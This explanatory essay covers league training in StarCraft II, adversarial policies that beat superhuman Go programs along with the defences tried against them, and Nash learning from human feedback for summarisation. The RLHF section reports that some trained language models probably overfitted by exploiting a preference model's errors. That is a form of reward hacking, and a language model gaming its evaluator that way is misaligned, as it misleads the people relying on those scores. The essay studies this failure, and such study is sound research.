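DeepMind tested the design in a reduced setting, with Protoss against Protoss on one map for 10 billion steps, about a twentieth as long as the full run. Vinyals and colleagues rated each version by Elo against a fixed set of test agents. They also compared the leagues' equilibrium mixtures by relative population performance.

| League | Main agent's Elo | Relative population performance |
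|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

An advantage of 284 Elo points means winning between 67% and 76% of games, depending on which of the paper's two versions of its rating formula is used. The gain may partly reflect the choice of test agents, because they included 20 league exploiters from the full run, and only the last version in the table had trained against such opponents. The steeper rise in the right-hand column is also hard to attribute to the main agents alone, because the exploiters belong to the population and its equilibrium mixture can include them directly. Each exploiter also needed its own computing power, which could have been used to train the main agents for longer.

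A separate comparison left out the exploiters and varied only how the main agent's opponents were chosen. The researchers measured forgetting as the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | 69% |
| Prioritised fictitious self-play | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
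| Half self-play, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play comes within 21 points of the best Elo, but on average the agent won just 46% of games against the past version that did best against it. By Elo alone, the last two rows look almost the same. Still, 46% is far from a complete cycle. A learner going round rock-paper-scissors would score zero on this measure once it had played all three moves, because one of its past versions would always beat it. The StarCraft agent forgot part of what it knew while its general skill kept improving.

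OpenAI Five trained against a similar mixture of opponents but had no exploiters. According to OpenAI's *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), it played 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against past versions. Each past version had a quality score that fell whenever the current version beat it, and versions with higher scores were chosen as opponents more often. OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions in 2019 and won 99.4% of its games against the public, although Vinyals and colleagues point out that OpenAI had simplified some rules and restricted the choice of characters. Human players did find tricks against it, which is unsurprising because no agent in training was assigned to look for them.

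### The contribution of human games

Human data made a larger difference than any choice of opponents. Without it, AlphaStar's Elo in the reduced setting was 149, below the 418 of the game's own "very easy" bot. Imitating human games without reinforcement learning gave 936, and reinforcement learning that started from the imitating network reached only 1,020. Adding a penalty for moving away from that network, measured by KL divergence, raised the rating to 1,400. Rewarding the agent for following build orders (the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and units) sampled from human games raised it further, to 1,540.

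A learner needs this help because, as Vinyals and colleagues explain, an agent that is good with ground units will lose more games if it starts building aircraft and uses them badly. It would have to stumble on thousands of suitable actions in a row to find out that aircraft are worthwhile. Human games already contain such strategies, and the penalty and the sampled build orders keep the agent using them.

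The penalty also makes it harder to tell how much the league did to prevent cycles. The penalty works like the regularisation that keeps a rock-paper-scissors learner from spiralling outward, and DeepMind credits imitation during training with preventing forgetting. The self-play agent that scored 46% presumably had this protection too, so self-play without human data might forget more. The exploiters also depend on human data, since each reset returns them to the network trained to imitate human play. The experiments therefore show that exploiters help agents that already know how people play, but not what a league would achieve without that knowledge.

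### Results and the evidence against cycling

The full run lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 players. DeepMind then entered the main agents anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official online service, where they won 61 of their final 90 games. Their ratings placed them above 99.8% of ranked human players and in Grandmaster, the top division, with all three races. The imitating networks had ranked above 84% of players, and the agents from day 27 were in the top 0.5%.

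Vinyals and colleagues presented evidence that training had not cycled. They computed the Nash equilibrium among the stored players at successive points in the run and found that it gave most of its weight to recent players. One player from day 20 was part of the equilibrium for five days before newer ones displaced it completely. If training had cycled, old players would have become useful again and returned to the mixture. The main agents also did increasingly well against 17 strategies that the researchers had kept out of the league, and the main exploiters did worse over time.

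The researchers also counted cycles of three players in which each beat the next in at least 70% of games. About 3,000,000 of these cycles included an exploiter, and only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Part of the gap exists because there were fewer main agents. But if a third of the players were main agents, three random main agents would still be more than 500 times less likely to form a cycle than a random group of three that included an exploiter. The game therefore contains many cycles, but the main agents rarely formed them among themselves, at least with such wide margins.

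All of this compares AlphaStar with opponents that DeepMind had trained, so it gives good evidence that the main agents didn't regress and much weaker evidence that they had no exploitable flaws. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the anonymous matches on Battle.net don't measure how AlphaStar would perform against people who play it repeatedly and look for weaknesses. DeepMind stopped the midpoint evaluation early because the program's anonymity had been compromised.

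*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the published recordings of these matches, AlphaStar rarely scouted its opponents, and Grandmaster players beat it easily with unusual strategies such as the cannon rush, an early attack that plants defensive cannons near the opponent's base. A few recorded losses don't establish how often this would work. But DeepMind's 17 held-out strategies included a cannon rush, so testing against an agent that used the strategy was evidently not enough to make AlphaStar safe against people who used it.

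### Leagues after AlphaStar

AlphaStar's league also needed a lot of computing power. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) puts the total at 3,072 cores of Google's TPU chips and 50,400 ordinary processor cores, enough to run 192,000 games at once. Their Tencent team had 144 graphics processors and generated training data at about 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed. They limited the problem to Zerg against Zerg on one map and rebuilt the league with one main agent and four exploiters. In several attempts, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used only a few kinds of unit.

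The main difficulty was resetting the exploiters. With so much less computing power, an exploiter would have needed more than ten days to complete one training period of AlphaStar's length. Shorter periods produced exploiters too weak to challenge the main agent, which was never reset. Han and colleagues therefore started some exploiters from networks specialised in a particular unit or strategy. Others resumed from an earlier exploiter that still won between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent, and went back to the beginning only if no such exploiter existed.

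In week-long tests, these changes made the main agents clearly stronger than those of the rebuilt AlphaStar league. The final program, trained for 57 days with some hand-written rules as well, won 35 of 36 games against Master and Grandmaster players. Each Grandmaster session lasted at most five games, so these results are weak evidence of how it would fare against a player with time to study it.

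Han and colleagues also noticed that AlphaStar's main exploiters could rarely keep up with its main agents later in training. Vinyals and colleagues had interpreted this as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust, but it could equally mean that the exploiters could no longer find the remaining weaknesses. Huang and colleagues argue for the second explanation, based on their own smaller version of the league, in which the exploiters also became ineffective.

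To fix this, they gave most exploiters a specific build order to learn. Some exploiters started from the current main agent and refined one of its most successful build orders. Others started from the imitating network and learned a build order that the main agent could not yet carry out properly. After five days of training, the main agent from the smaller AlphaStar league won only 6% of games against the toughest of the other versions' main agents. This worst-case win rate rose to 21% with the new exploiters, and to 50% when the agents also learned to scout and to predict the opponent's strategy.

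After ten days, the researchers tested the main agents from the AlphaStar copy and the full new method against every player from both leagues. The copy won 70% of its games on average but only 1% against its worst opponent. The new agent won 84% on average and 44% against its worst opponent. Some of its advantage may come from having trained against exploiters that the copy had never faced. But those exploiters still show that the copy had serious weaknesses that training against its own exploiters had not removed.

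Huang and colleagues also ran the kind of test that AlphaStar's evaluation lacked. After their program had trained for 50 days, they invited three professional players to play 20 games each against it and encouraged them to look for its weaknesses in different ways. The players could study recordings between games, and two of them chose a contract that paid more for a win. The program finished 10–10, 12–8 and 10–10. Its 32 wins in 60 games are close to even, though Huang and colleagues call it superhuman. It led all three players early on, and its win rate fell as they learned more about it. The series was too short to show whether the rate would have kept falling.

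## Weak adversaries that beat the strongest Go programs

The three professionals who looked for weaknesses in Huang and colleagues' StarCraft program had 60 games in total, but a learning program can play far more. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary over about a million games to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary learned to win almost every game against KataGo, although human beginners can beat the adversary.

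KataGo trains by self-play, like AlphaZero. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. Visits per move measure the amount of search. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo without search plays like a weak professional, and that it overtakes the best humans at about 128 visits.

### Training against a frozen copy

In self-play, both sides keep learning, but Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained only its opponent, the adversary. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, so it looked for moves that work against KataGo rather than good moves in general. It could query the network but had no access to the weights. An untrained adversary would learn little from losing every game to KataGo at full strength, so it started against an early version. Whenever it won often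 enough, it moved on to later versions, and then to KataGo with more search.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules it had trained on. This adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, but a hand-written rule against early passing stopped the attack completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the patched program.

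This adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the adversary slowly encloses from outside and captures. A human could easily save the ring, for example by capturing the small group inside it first. KataGo's predicted chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues call this the cyclic attack, after the shape of the stones, but "ring attack" is less confusing here because the shape is unrelated to non-transitive cycles.

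| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary used only 600 visits. At 10 million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits and gave it a billion visits to find a saving move. It chose a losing move in all five.

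Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, according to the original estimate, or 10% according to a later one.

### A cycle from beginner to superhuman

One of the researchers, a Go novice, played the adversary with each colour and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The adversary also played over 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS, where it was ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. Its search assumed that opponents would reply like KataGo, which may have lost it some games, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much. The results form a cycle in which KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo.

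Unlike rock, paper and scissors, which are equally strong, the players in the Go cycle range from novices to KataGo, a program far stronger than any human. The adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo would put it about 620 Elo points above that program, but its results against people would put it near the bottom of the scale. No single rating fits both sets of results, and anyone who selected training opponents by their average results would discard the adversary.

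Nash clustering doesn't distinguish cycles among equally strong players from cycles among players of very different strengths. Suppose the players are KataGo, a professional, an amateur and the adversary, and the better player always wins except that the adversary beats KataGo. The Nash equilibrium gives KataGo, the professional and the adversary a probability of one third each, so these three form the first cluster. The amateur is placed in the second cluster despite always beating the adversary. A large first cluster can therefore contain a specialist that beats only one opponent.

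### Why ratings and self-play missed it

Rings are very rare in normal play, so a rating based on ordinary games barely depends on how well a program handles them. Self-play also hides the weakness, because both copies of the network misjudge a ring in the same way. The side that could capture it will probably miss the chance, and the side that built it then gets no signal of a mistake. Testing against past versions helps little when they share the weakness. People, including professionals, had been using KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited the weakness before.

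Further self-play can make the problem worse. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained two new Go programs from scratch and tested them against ring adversaries during training. Both became vulnerable early, and the original adversary's win rate rose as the programs got stronger. Wang and colleagues found a possible reason in games between a half-trained adversary and a very early version of KataGo. The weak version often escaped because it made many unnecessary defensive captures, as human beginners do. A stronger player skips these moves to gain points elsewhere.

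Wang and colleagues present their cycle as evidence against the expectation, drawn from the spinning-top hypothesis, that results involving very strong players are mostly transitive. The cycle does not contradict the hypothesis itself, which rules out cycles only at perfect play, and KataGo is evidently far from perfect. But the samples that supported the hypothesis could not have contained this cycle. They used 3×3 and 4×4 Go boards, whereas the ring adversary wins only on boards of 12×12 or larger, and none of the sampled Go agents had trained to beat one particular opponent. Games between strong players may well be almost perfectly transitive, but they don't show how those players would do against a specialist with a novice's general ability, so a program near the top of the spinning top is not necessarily hard to exploit.

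### Three defences

Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of removing the weakness. They trained new adversaries against each finished defence, because a program that beats a known attack may still lose to a new one.

KataGo's developer, David Wu, introduced the first defence in December 2022, when he began starting 0.08% of the program's self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. That share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary almost stopped winning. After Wang and colleagues trained it further, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits against the May 2023 network. It had also become more specialised, since its win rate against the original KataGo fell from 97% to 56%.

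Tseng and colleagues repeated the attack on later networks. Against the network of December 2023, one new adversary used a variant of the ring attack. Another used an unrelated trick they call the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating earlier positions. Wu added positions from both attacks to the training games. By May 2024, the ring variant's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack's win rate at 512 visits had dropped from 91% to zero. A third adversary beat the May 2024 network with a larger ring. It started from an existing adversary and needed only 293 more GPU-days of training, less than 1% of what KataGo had used.

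The second defence alternated defence and attack for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. After the ninth round of defence, the researchers gave the latest adversary one more round of training against the final KataGo. They also trained a new adversary against it that had not played any of the earlier versions. The new adversary started from an early checkpoint that didn't yet use the ring attack, but it ended up using one.

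The third defence replaced the convolutional network that KataGo and similar programs use. Convolutional networks process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails on large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. At 65,536 visits it plays at about the level of the best humans. Without further training, the original adversary still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, which is more than a player of novice strength could win by ordinary play.

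| Defence | New adversary | Defender's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
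| Nine rounds | Latest adversary, trained further | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Latest adversary, trained further | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Fresh adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The compute shares include the training of any earlier adversary the new one started from. The last figure is so high mainly because the transformer program had a short training run of 563 GPU-days. Adapting the original adversary to that program took 409 GPU-days.

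The defences made attacks harder. The fresh adversary's win rate against the nine-round KataGo fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096, and a second new adversary's fell from 91% to 5%. But the further-trained adversary shows that some attacks still work against deep search, and Tseng and colleagues found it hard to predict when a training run would find one. The original ring adversary made little progress for hundreds of GPU-days before it suddenly improved.

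Over the nine rounds of attack and defence, each new KataGo usually beat all the earlier adversaries when given at least modest search, and each new adversary could usually beat the earlier versions of KataGo. The rounds therefore didn't form a cycle. The defender kept its old games in its training data, which probably prevented forgetting, but it still lost to each new adversary.

### Missing opponents or poor generalisation

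Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of these weaknesses, because an opponent with the same strength and the same way of evaluating positions gives a program little reason to explore. KataGo quickly learned to beat any fixed adversary it trained against, so its network can learn at least those specific defences. The nine rounds of defence took 282 GPU-days in total, while the attacks took 5,114.

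The weakness also appears in Go programs that other teams trained by self-play. Without further training, the ring adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which are superhuman. A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the attack from game records, won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo bot on KGS, and also beat Leela Zero. These results rule out a fault peculiar to KataGo, but they cannot show that self-play is the cause, because all these programs also rely on deep neural networks.

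The other explanation is that the networks learn each ring as a separate case. To a human, the ring attacks in the nine rounds are essentially the same, and anyone who can stop one can stop the others. But the attacks differed in details such as the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it, and these differences were enough to defeat a program that had just trained against eight earlier variants. Wu hypothesizes, more specifically, that information travels around the ring inside the network, and that the network cannot detect when the information has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties (the empty points next to a group, which an opponent must fill to capture it) several times and overestimate the group's safety. Training on more examples could correct the count for familiar rings without teaching the network a general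 way to count liberties.

Evidence from inside the network fits both explanations. Wang and colleagues compared positions that were nearly identical except that one contained a complete ring. A few channels in one layer responded very differently to the two, and training on ring positions changed the same channels. That change could be a general correction or a patch for the rings in the training data. The transformer result suggests that the fault isn't specific to convolutional networks, although Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid it. They also cite concurrent work in which a hybrid of the two designs handled a set of ring positions better than a convolutional network of similar size but still misjudged some of them.

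The nine-round experiment is a weak test of what a varied population could do, because each adversary continued from the last and all of them used rings. AlphaStar's main exploiters instead restarted after each attempt. In Go, restarting from the early checkpoint produced the gift attack in one run and another ring attack in a different run, so it adds variety only some of the time. It also takes a lot of compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method that searches for situations in which an agent fails, without training an opponent. This might provide positions like those Wu selected by hand and use less compute, but the network would still have to generalise from them.

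The evidence suggests that the weakness survived years of self-play because the training lacked opponents that exploited it, and that it came back after every defence because the network generalised poorly. If so, training against a population would help, but the number of opponents needed would depend on how much the network learns from each one, and it did not learn enough from nine adversaries. Wang et al. and Tseng et al. both propose policy-space response oracles as a possible remedy, but neither team trained a Go program that way and then attacked it with new adversaries.

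## Nash learning from human feedback on text summaries

No rule decides which of two summaries or answers is better, the way the rules of Go and StarCraft II decide who has won, so developers train language models on people's choices between pairs of responses. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model to these choices. The reward model gives each response one score, and the Bradley–Terry model converts the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that people prefer one to the other, much as Elo ratings do for chess players. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Scores cannot form a cycle, so if people's choices form one, the reward model must get some of those choices wrong.

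*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) replaces the scores with a game between two language models. Both models respond to the same prompt, and the winner is the one whose response a randomly chosen person would prefer. The goal is a model that no other model beats on average. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) attributes this goal to earlier work by Wang, Liu and Jin, and a version that includes the penalty to Munos and colleagues.

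### The preference game

A language model is a policy, π, that gives every possible response to a prompt some probability. The preference function P(y ≻ y′ | x) is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y′ for prompt x. Averaging it over prompts and over both policies' responses gives P(π ≻ π′), the win rate of π against π′. Munos and colleagues look for

π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

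The inner minimum is π's win rate against the opponent that does best against it, and the outer maximum selects the policy whose worst win rate is highest. That worst win rate cannot exceed 50%, because every policy ties with itself. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that some policy reaches 50%, and it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to use that policy.

Voting theorists have known the same idea since the 1960s as a maximal lottery, which picks the winner of an election at random with carefully chosen probabilities. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that the maximal lottery is unique except when there are certain ties. If one response beats every other in pairwise comparisons, the lottery always picks it. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that an equilibrium policy must randomise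 unless such a response exists.

In practice, the preference function is itself a trained model, which is most accurate for responses like those in its training data. Munos and colleagues therefore charge each player for moving away from a reference policy, r, usually the starting language model:

P_β(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − β KL(π, r) + β KL(π′, r)

The win rate is linear in each policy because it is an average over that policy's responses, and the KL divergence is strictly convex. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the payoff is therefore strictly concave in a player's own policy and strictly convex in the opponent's. The minimax theorem extends to such games, so an equilibrium exists. It is also unique. If there were two equilibrium policies, both would be best responses to the first, because equilibrium strategies in a zero-sum game are interchangeable.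 But a strictly concave payoff has only one maximum, so the two policies must be the same.

Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, give a condition that identifies this equilibrium:

π(y) ∝ r(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π)/β)

The equilibrium policy raises the reference probability of responses that do well against the policy itself, and a smaller β makes it more selective.

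### Three types of people and three answers

Munos and colleagues illustrate the difference from RLHF with three possible answers, here called A, B and C, and three types of people. Each type cares about only one comparison and chooses at random in the other two. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and the other two types make up 1/3 + ε/2 each. With ε = 0.1, the preferences are as follows.

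| Type | Share of people | Preference | Result in the whole population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.3% | B over A | B beats A with 61.7% |
| 2 | 38.3% | A over C | A beats C with 69.2% |
| 3 | 38.3% | C over B | C beats B with 69.2% |

For example, B gets all of type 1's votes against A and half of the remaining 76.7%, for a total of 61.7%. The three results form a cycle, although no single type's strict preferences do. Munos and colleagues also show that a cycle can arise when everyone has a complete ranking. If one person ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one.

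To find the equilibrium, let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three answers, and measure each win by its margin above 50%. An equilibrium that uses all three answers must make them equally good against the mixture. Since the mixture ties with itself, each answer's average margin must be zero:

A: 19.2c − 11.7b = 0

B: 11.7a − 19.2c = 0

C: 19.2b − 19.2a = 0

The third equation gives a = b, and the first then gives c = 0.61b. Since the probabilities add up to one, they are 0.383, 0.383 and 0.233.

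For any cycle of three, the same calculation gives each answer a weight proportional to the margin between the other two. Here the weights of A, B and C are in the ratio 19.2 : 19.2 : 11.7. This is also why scissors got half the probability in the earlier version of rock-paper-scissors, where paper's win over rock, the one result that doesn't involve scissors, counted double.

Munos and colleagues argue that this mixture reflects the diversity of people's preferences better than a single answer would. It avoids giving everyone an answer when a majority would prefer another, but it does not represent groups in proportion to their size. If type 1 grows, B's margin over A grows, and the rule gives more weight to C, which type 1 has no opinion about. In this example, each answer's probability equals the share of people who are indifferent to it.

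A reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons ranks the answers by their total wins, as Elo ratings do. With ε = 0.1, A averages 53.8% against the other two answers, C 50% and B 46.3%. The fitted scores are about 0.10, 0 and −0.10, which imply that A beats B 55% of the time, but A wins only 38%. A language model trained to maximise the score always answers A. If ε is negative, the order reverses and the model always answers B, however small the change in the population. The equilibrium probabilities change only slightly near ε = 0.

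The switch is sudden only because this example leaves out the penalty that RLHF normally includes. With a uniform reference policy and a penalty of 0.05, the score-trained model would choose A 87% of the time, C 12% and B 2%, and these probabilities would change continuously with ε. The model would still favour the wrong answer between A and B.

The reward model also depends on which pairs people compare. Suppose the training pairs come from a language model that gives answer C 10% of the time and answers A and B 45% each. Most comparisons between different answers are then between A and B, and B gets the highest score, although nobody's preferences have changed. A preference model takes both responses as input, so with enough data it learns each comparison separately. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with limited data, the preference model also depends on the pairs in its training set.

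Another example in the paper shows that average scores and win rates can rank policies differently even without a cycle. Three answers have Bradley–Terry scores of 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy must choose the first answer twice as often as the second. Choosing only the first two answers, in a 2:1 ratio, gives the highest average score, 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always choosing the third. But the third answer beats that mixture in 50.5% of comparisons. So even if preferences contained no cycles, maximizing score and maximizing win rate could produce different models when training restricts the policy.

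### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues' main algorithm, Nash-MD, is named after mirror descent, the family of methods that includes multiplicative weights. It repeats two steps. First, it builds an opponent by mixing the current policy with the reference policy:

π̃ₜ(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ηβ) · r(y)^(ηβ)

This is a geometric mixture, which multiplies powers of the two probabilities and rescales the results to add up to one. Then it raises the probability of responses that do well against this opponent:

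πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ π̃ₜ(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ π̃ₜ))

Regularised multiplicative weights, described earlier for rock-paper-scissors, uses almost the same update but calculates win rates against the current policy instead of the mixture.

In the three-answer example, suppose the reference is uniform, η = 1 and β = 0.1, and the current policy answers A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. Mixing this policy with the reference gives 76.5% A, 11.8% B and 11.8% C. Against the mixture, A wins 50.9% of comparisons, B 56.7% and C 37.6%. Reweighting the mixture towards answers with higher win rates gives a new policy of 77.1% A, 12.6% B and 10.4% C. The policy has moved towards B because B tends to beat A, the most frequent answer.

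Fictitious play would need every earlier language model, or some way to imitate their average. Nash-MD needs only the current model and the reference model, and the penalty requires the reference model anyway. Munos and colleagues also prove that the final policy converges, so there is no need to average afterwards. If Dₜ is the KL divergence between the regularised equilibrium and the policy after t updates, then

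Dₜ₊₁ ≤ (1 − ηβ) Dₜ + 2η²

The first term shrinks the distance, and the second limits the error from taking a step of finite size. If η decreases as 2/(β(t + 2)), the distance after T updates is below 8/(β²(T + 1)). This guarantee is weak when the penalty is small. With β = 0.008, the value used in the experiments, it takes about 125,000 updates to guarantee a distance of 1. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves a faster rate for a related algorithm, and Chen and colleagues obtain convergence without the penalty.

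### From the algorithm to a neural network

The algorithm assumes a table with the probability of every response, which is impossible for text. The version for language models instead repeats the following steps:

1. Draw a prompt, and generate one response from the current model and one from the opponent.
2. Use the preference model to estimate the probability that the first response wins.
3. Change the current model's weights to make its response more likely if that probability is above 50% and less likely if it is below, with a correction for the KL penalty.

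Sampling exactly from the opponent, a geometric mixture of two models, would require adding up the products for all possible responses to rescale them. An ordinary average would not need this sum, because one could toss a coin and let the chosen model write the whole response. To avoid the sum, Munos and colleagues mix the two models' log-probabilities one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. This takes little compute, but rescaling at every token gives a somewhat different distribution over whole responses, and they leave the effect of the difference to future work.

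They also set the mixture independently of the step size. The opponent gives answer y a probability proportional to π(y)^(1−α) · r(y)^α, where α stays fixed during training. With α = 0, the opponent is the current model, which is plain self-play. With α = 1, it is the starting model, and training looks for a best response to it. In the three-answer example with a uniform starting model, A wins 52.5% against the starting model, more than B or C. Training with α = 1 and a small penalty would therefore settle almost entirely on A, as with the reward model, and B would beat the resulting model.

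In the original algorithm, the share of the reference policy in the mixture shrinks to zero as the steps get smaller, so fixing α changes the policy that training can converge to. Calandriello and colleagues found that if training converges, the mixture of the trained policy and the reference policy is the equilibrium of a game with a larger penalty, β/(1 − α), and the trained policy is a best response to this mixture. With β = 0.008, the penalty rises to 0.0091 for α = 0.125 and to 0.032 for α = 0.75.

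The second algorithm, Nash-EMA, comes closer to fictitious play. It stores a single network whose weights are an exponential moving average of past models' weights. Averaging weights does not generally average behaviour, but Munos and colleagues cite evidence from other deep-learning work that it can be a reasonable approximation. Unlike fictitious play, Nash-EMA gives older models progressively less influence. With a decay factor of 0.999 per update, most of the average comes from the last couple of thousand updates.

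### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested these methods on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with short summaries, using 92,820 human comparisons between summaries. They trained a preference model and a reward model with 3 billion parameters each. On test pairs where the human raters were confident, the preference model agreed with them up to 78% of the time and the reward model up to 76%. The language models that wrote the summaries were smaller, with 770 million parameters according to Calandriello and colleagues. They all started from the same model, trained to imitate human-written summaries, and then trained for 10,000 steps.

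PaLM 2 Large, a much larger Google language model, then judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each pair of models. Calandriello and colleagues report that the models summarised news articles from the XSum dataset in this test, whereas the human comparisons used Reddit posts. Each figure in the table is the percentage of comparisons that the model in that row won, with a margin of error of at most 2.3 points.

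| Model | Against the starting model | Against RLHF | Against self-play | Against α = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 99.0 | 50.0 | 51.1 | 40.2 |
| Self-play (α = 0) | 98.3 | 48.9 | 50.0 | 40.8 |
| Nash-MD, α = 0.125 | 98.2 | 59.8 | 59.2 | 50.0 |
| Nash-MD, α = 0.25 | 98.9 | 51.9 | 50.4 | 42.5 |
| Nash-MD, α = 0.375 | 98.7 | 56.1 | 54.5 | 47.0 |
| Nash-MD, α = 0.5 | 98.5 | 50.1 | 49.9 | 36.9 |
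| Nash-MD, α = 0.625 | 98.2 | 43.6 | 45.1 | 36.2 |
| Nash-MD, α = 0.75 | 96.5 | 28.4 | 31.0 | 23.8 |
| Trained against the starting model (α = 1) | 94.3 | 14.8 | 21.1 | 16.3 |
| Nash-EMA, 0.999, final model | 97.0 | 46.8 | 44.5 | 39.1 |
| Nash-EMA, 0.999, averaged model | 97.7 | 47.7 | 46.4 | 40.0 |
| Nash-EMA, 0.9995, final model | 96.1 | 32.0 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| Nash-EMA, 0.9995, averaged model | 98.0 | 51.0 | 48.8 | 44.7 |

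The best mixing value was 0.125, followed by 0.375. Munos and colleagues conclude that values from 0.125 to 0.375 beat both ends of the range, but 0.25 led self-play by only 0.4 points, well within the margin of error. It also did worse than the values on either side, which suggests that chance differences between training runs matter as much as small changes in α. The margin of error doesn't include these differences because the table compares one model per setting.

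The result for α = 1 is clearer. This model was trained specifically to beat the starting model, yet did so less often than any of the others. Munos and colleagues suspect that it overfitted to the preference model by exploiting that model's errors on comparisons with one fixed opponent. They also note that they hadn't tuned the methods individually and that RLHF relied on a different trained model, so the experiment does not establish that one approach is better.

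Calandriello and colleagues, from the same group, repeated the comparison with separate tuning and three training runs for each method. They introduced online IPO. Its average update has the same direction as self-play's in the regularised game, but it learns from both responses in each pair instead of one. It beat Nash-MD 62% of the time, possibly because it uses data more efficiently. Their comparison of online IPO with a version that draws its responses from the geometric mixture is therefore a better test of mixing. Plain online IPO won 51.5% of the time, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points between runs, so the mixture no longer had a detectable advantage once both versions were tuned.

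### Cycles and the PaLM 2 judge

Neither team measured whether preferences among the summaries formed cycles. To do so, they would have needed people or the preference model to compare every pair among at least three summaries of the same text. They also did not check whether self-play cycled during training, for example by comparing successive checkpoints. Munos and colleagues mention cycling as a possible weakness of self-play, but their results do not show that avoiding it explains the success of α = 0.125.

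The full table of win rates contains a few apparent cycles. In one, RLHF beat self-play with a win rate of 51.1%, self-play beat the averaged Nash-EMA model with decay 0.9995 with 51.2%, and that model beat RLHF with 51.0%. All three leads are within the margin of error. The model with α = 0.125 beat every other model, so the equilibrium of this table would be to choose it every time.

A statistically clear cycle between models would not prove that preferences between summaries are cyclic. Munos and colleagues give an example in which policies pick numbers and the higher number always wins. One policy picks 2, 4 or 9 at random, another 1, 6 or 8, and a third 3, 5 or 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. The numbers themselves are still transitively ranked, and always picking 9 is unbeatable. Conversely, win rates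 averaged over thousands of prompts can look transitive even when the summaries for individual prompts form cycles in different directions.

An independent judge helps detect overfitting to the preference model. Self-play beat RLHF 74% of the time according to the preference model used in training, with the KL penalties included. With PaLM 2 as the judge, the figure was 49%. Some of this gap may come from the penalties, but some probably arises because self-play was trained on the same preference model that scored it.

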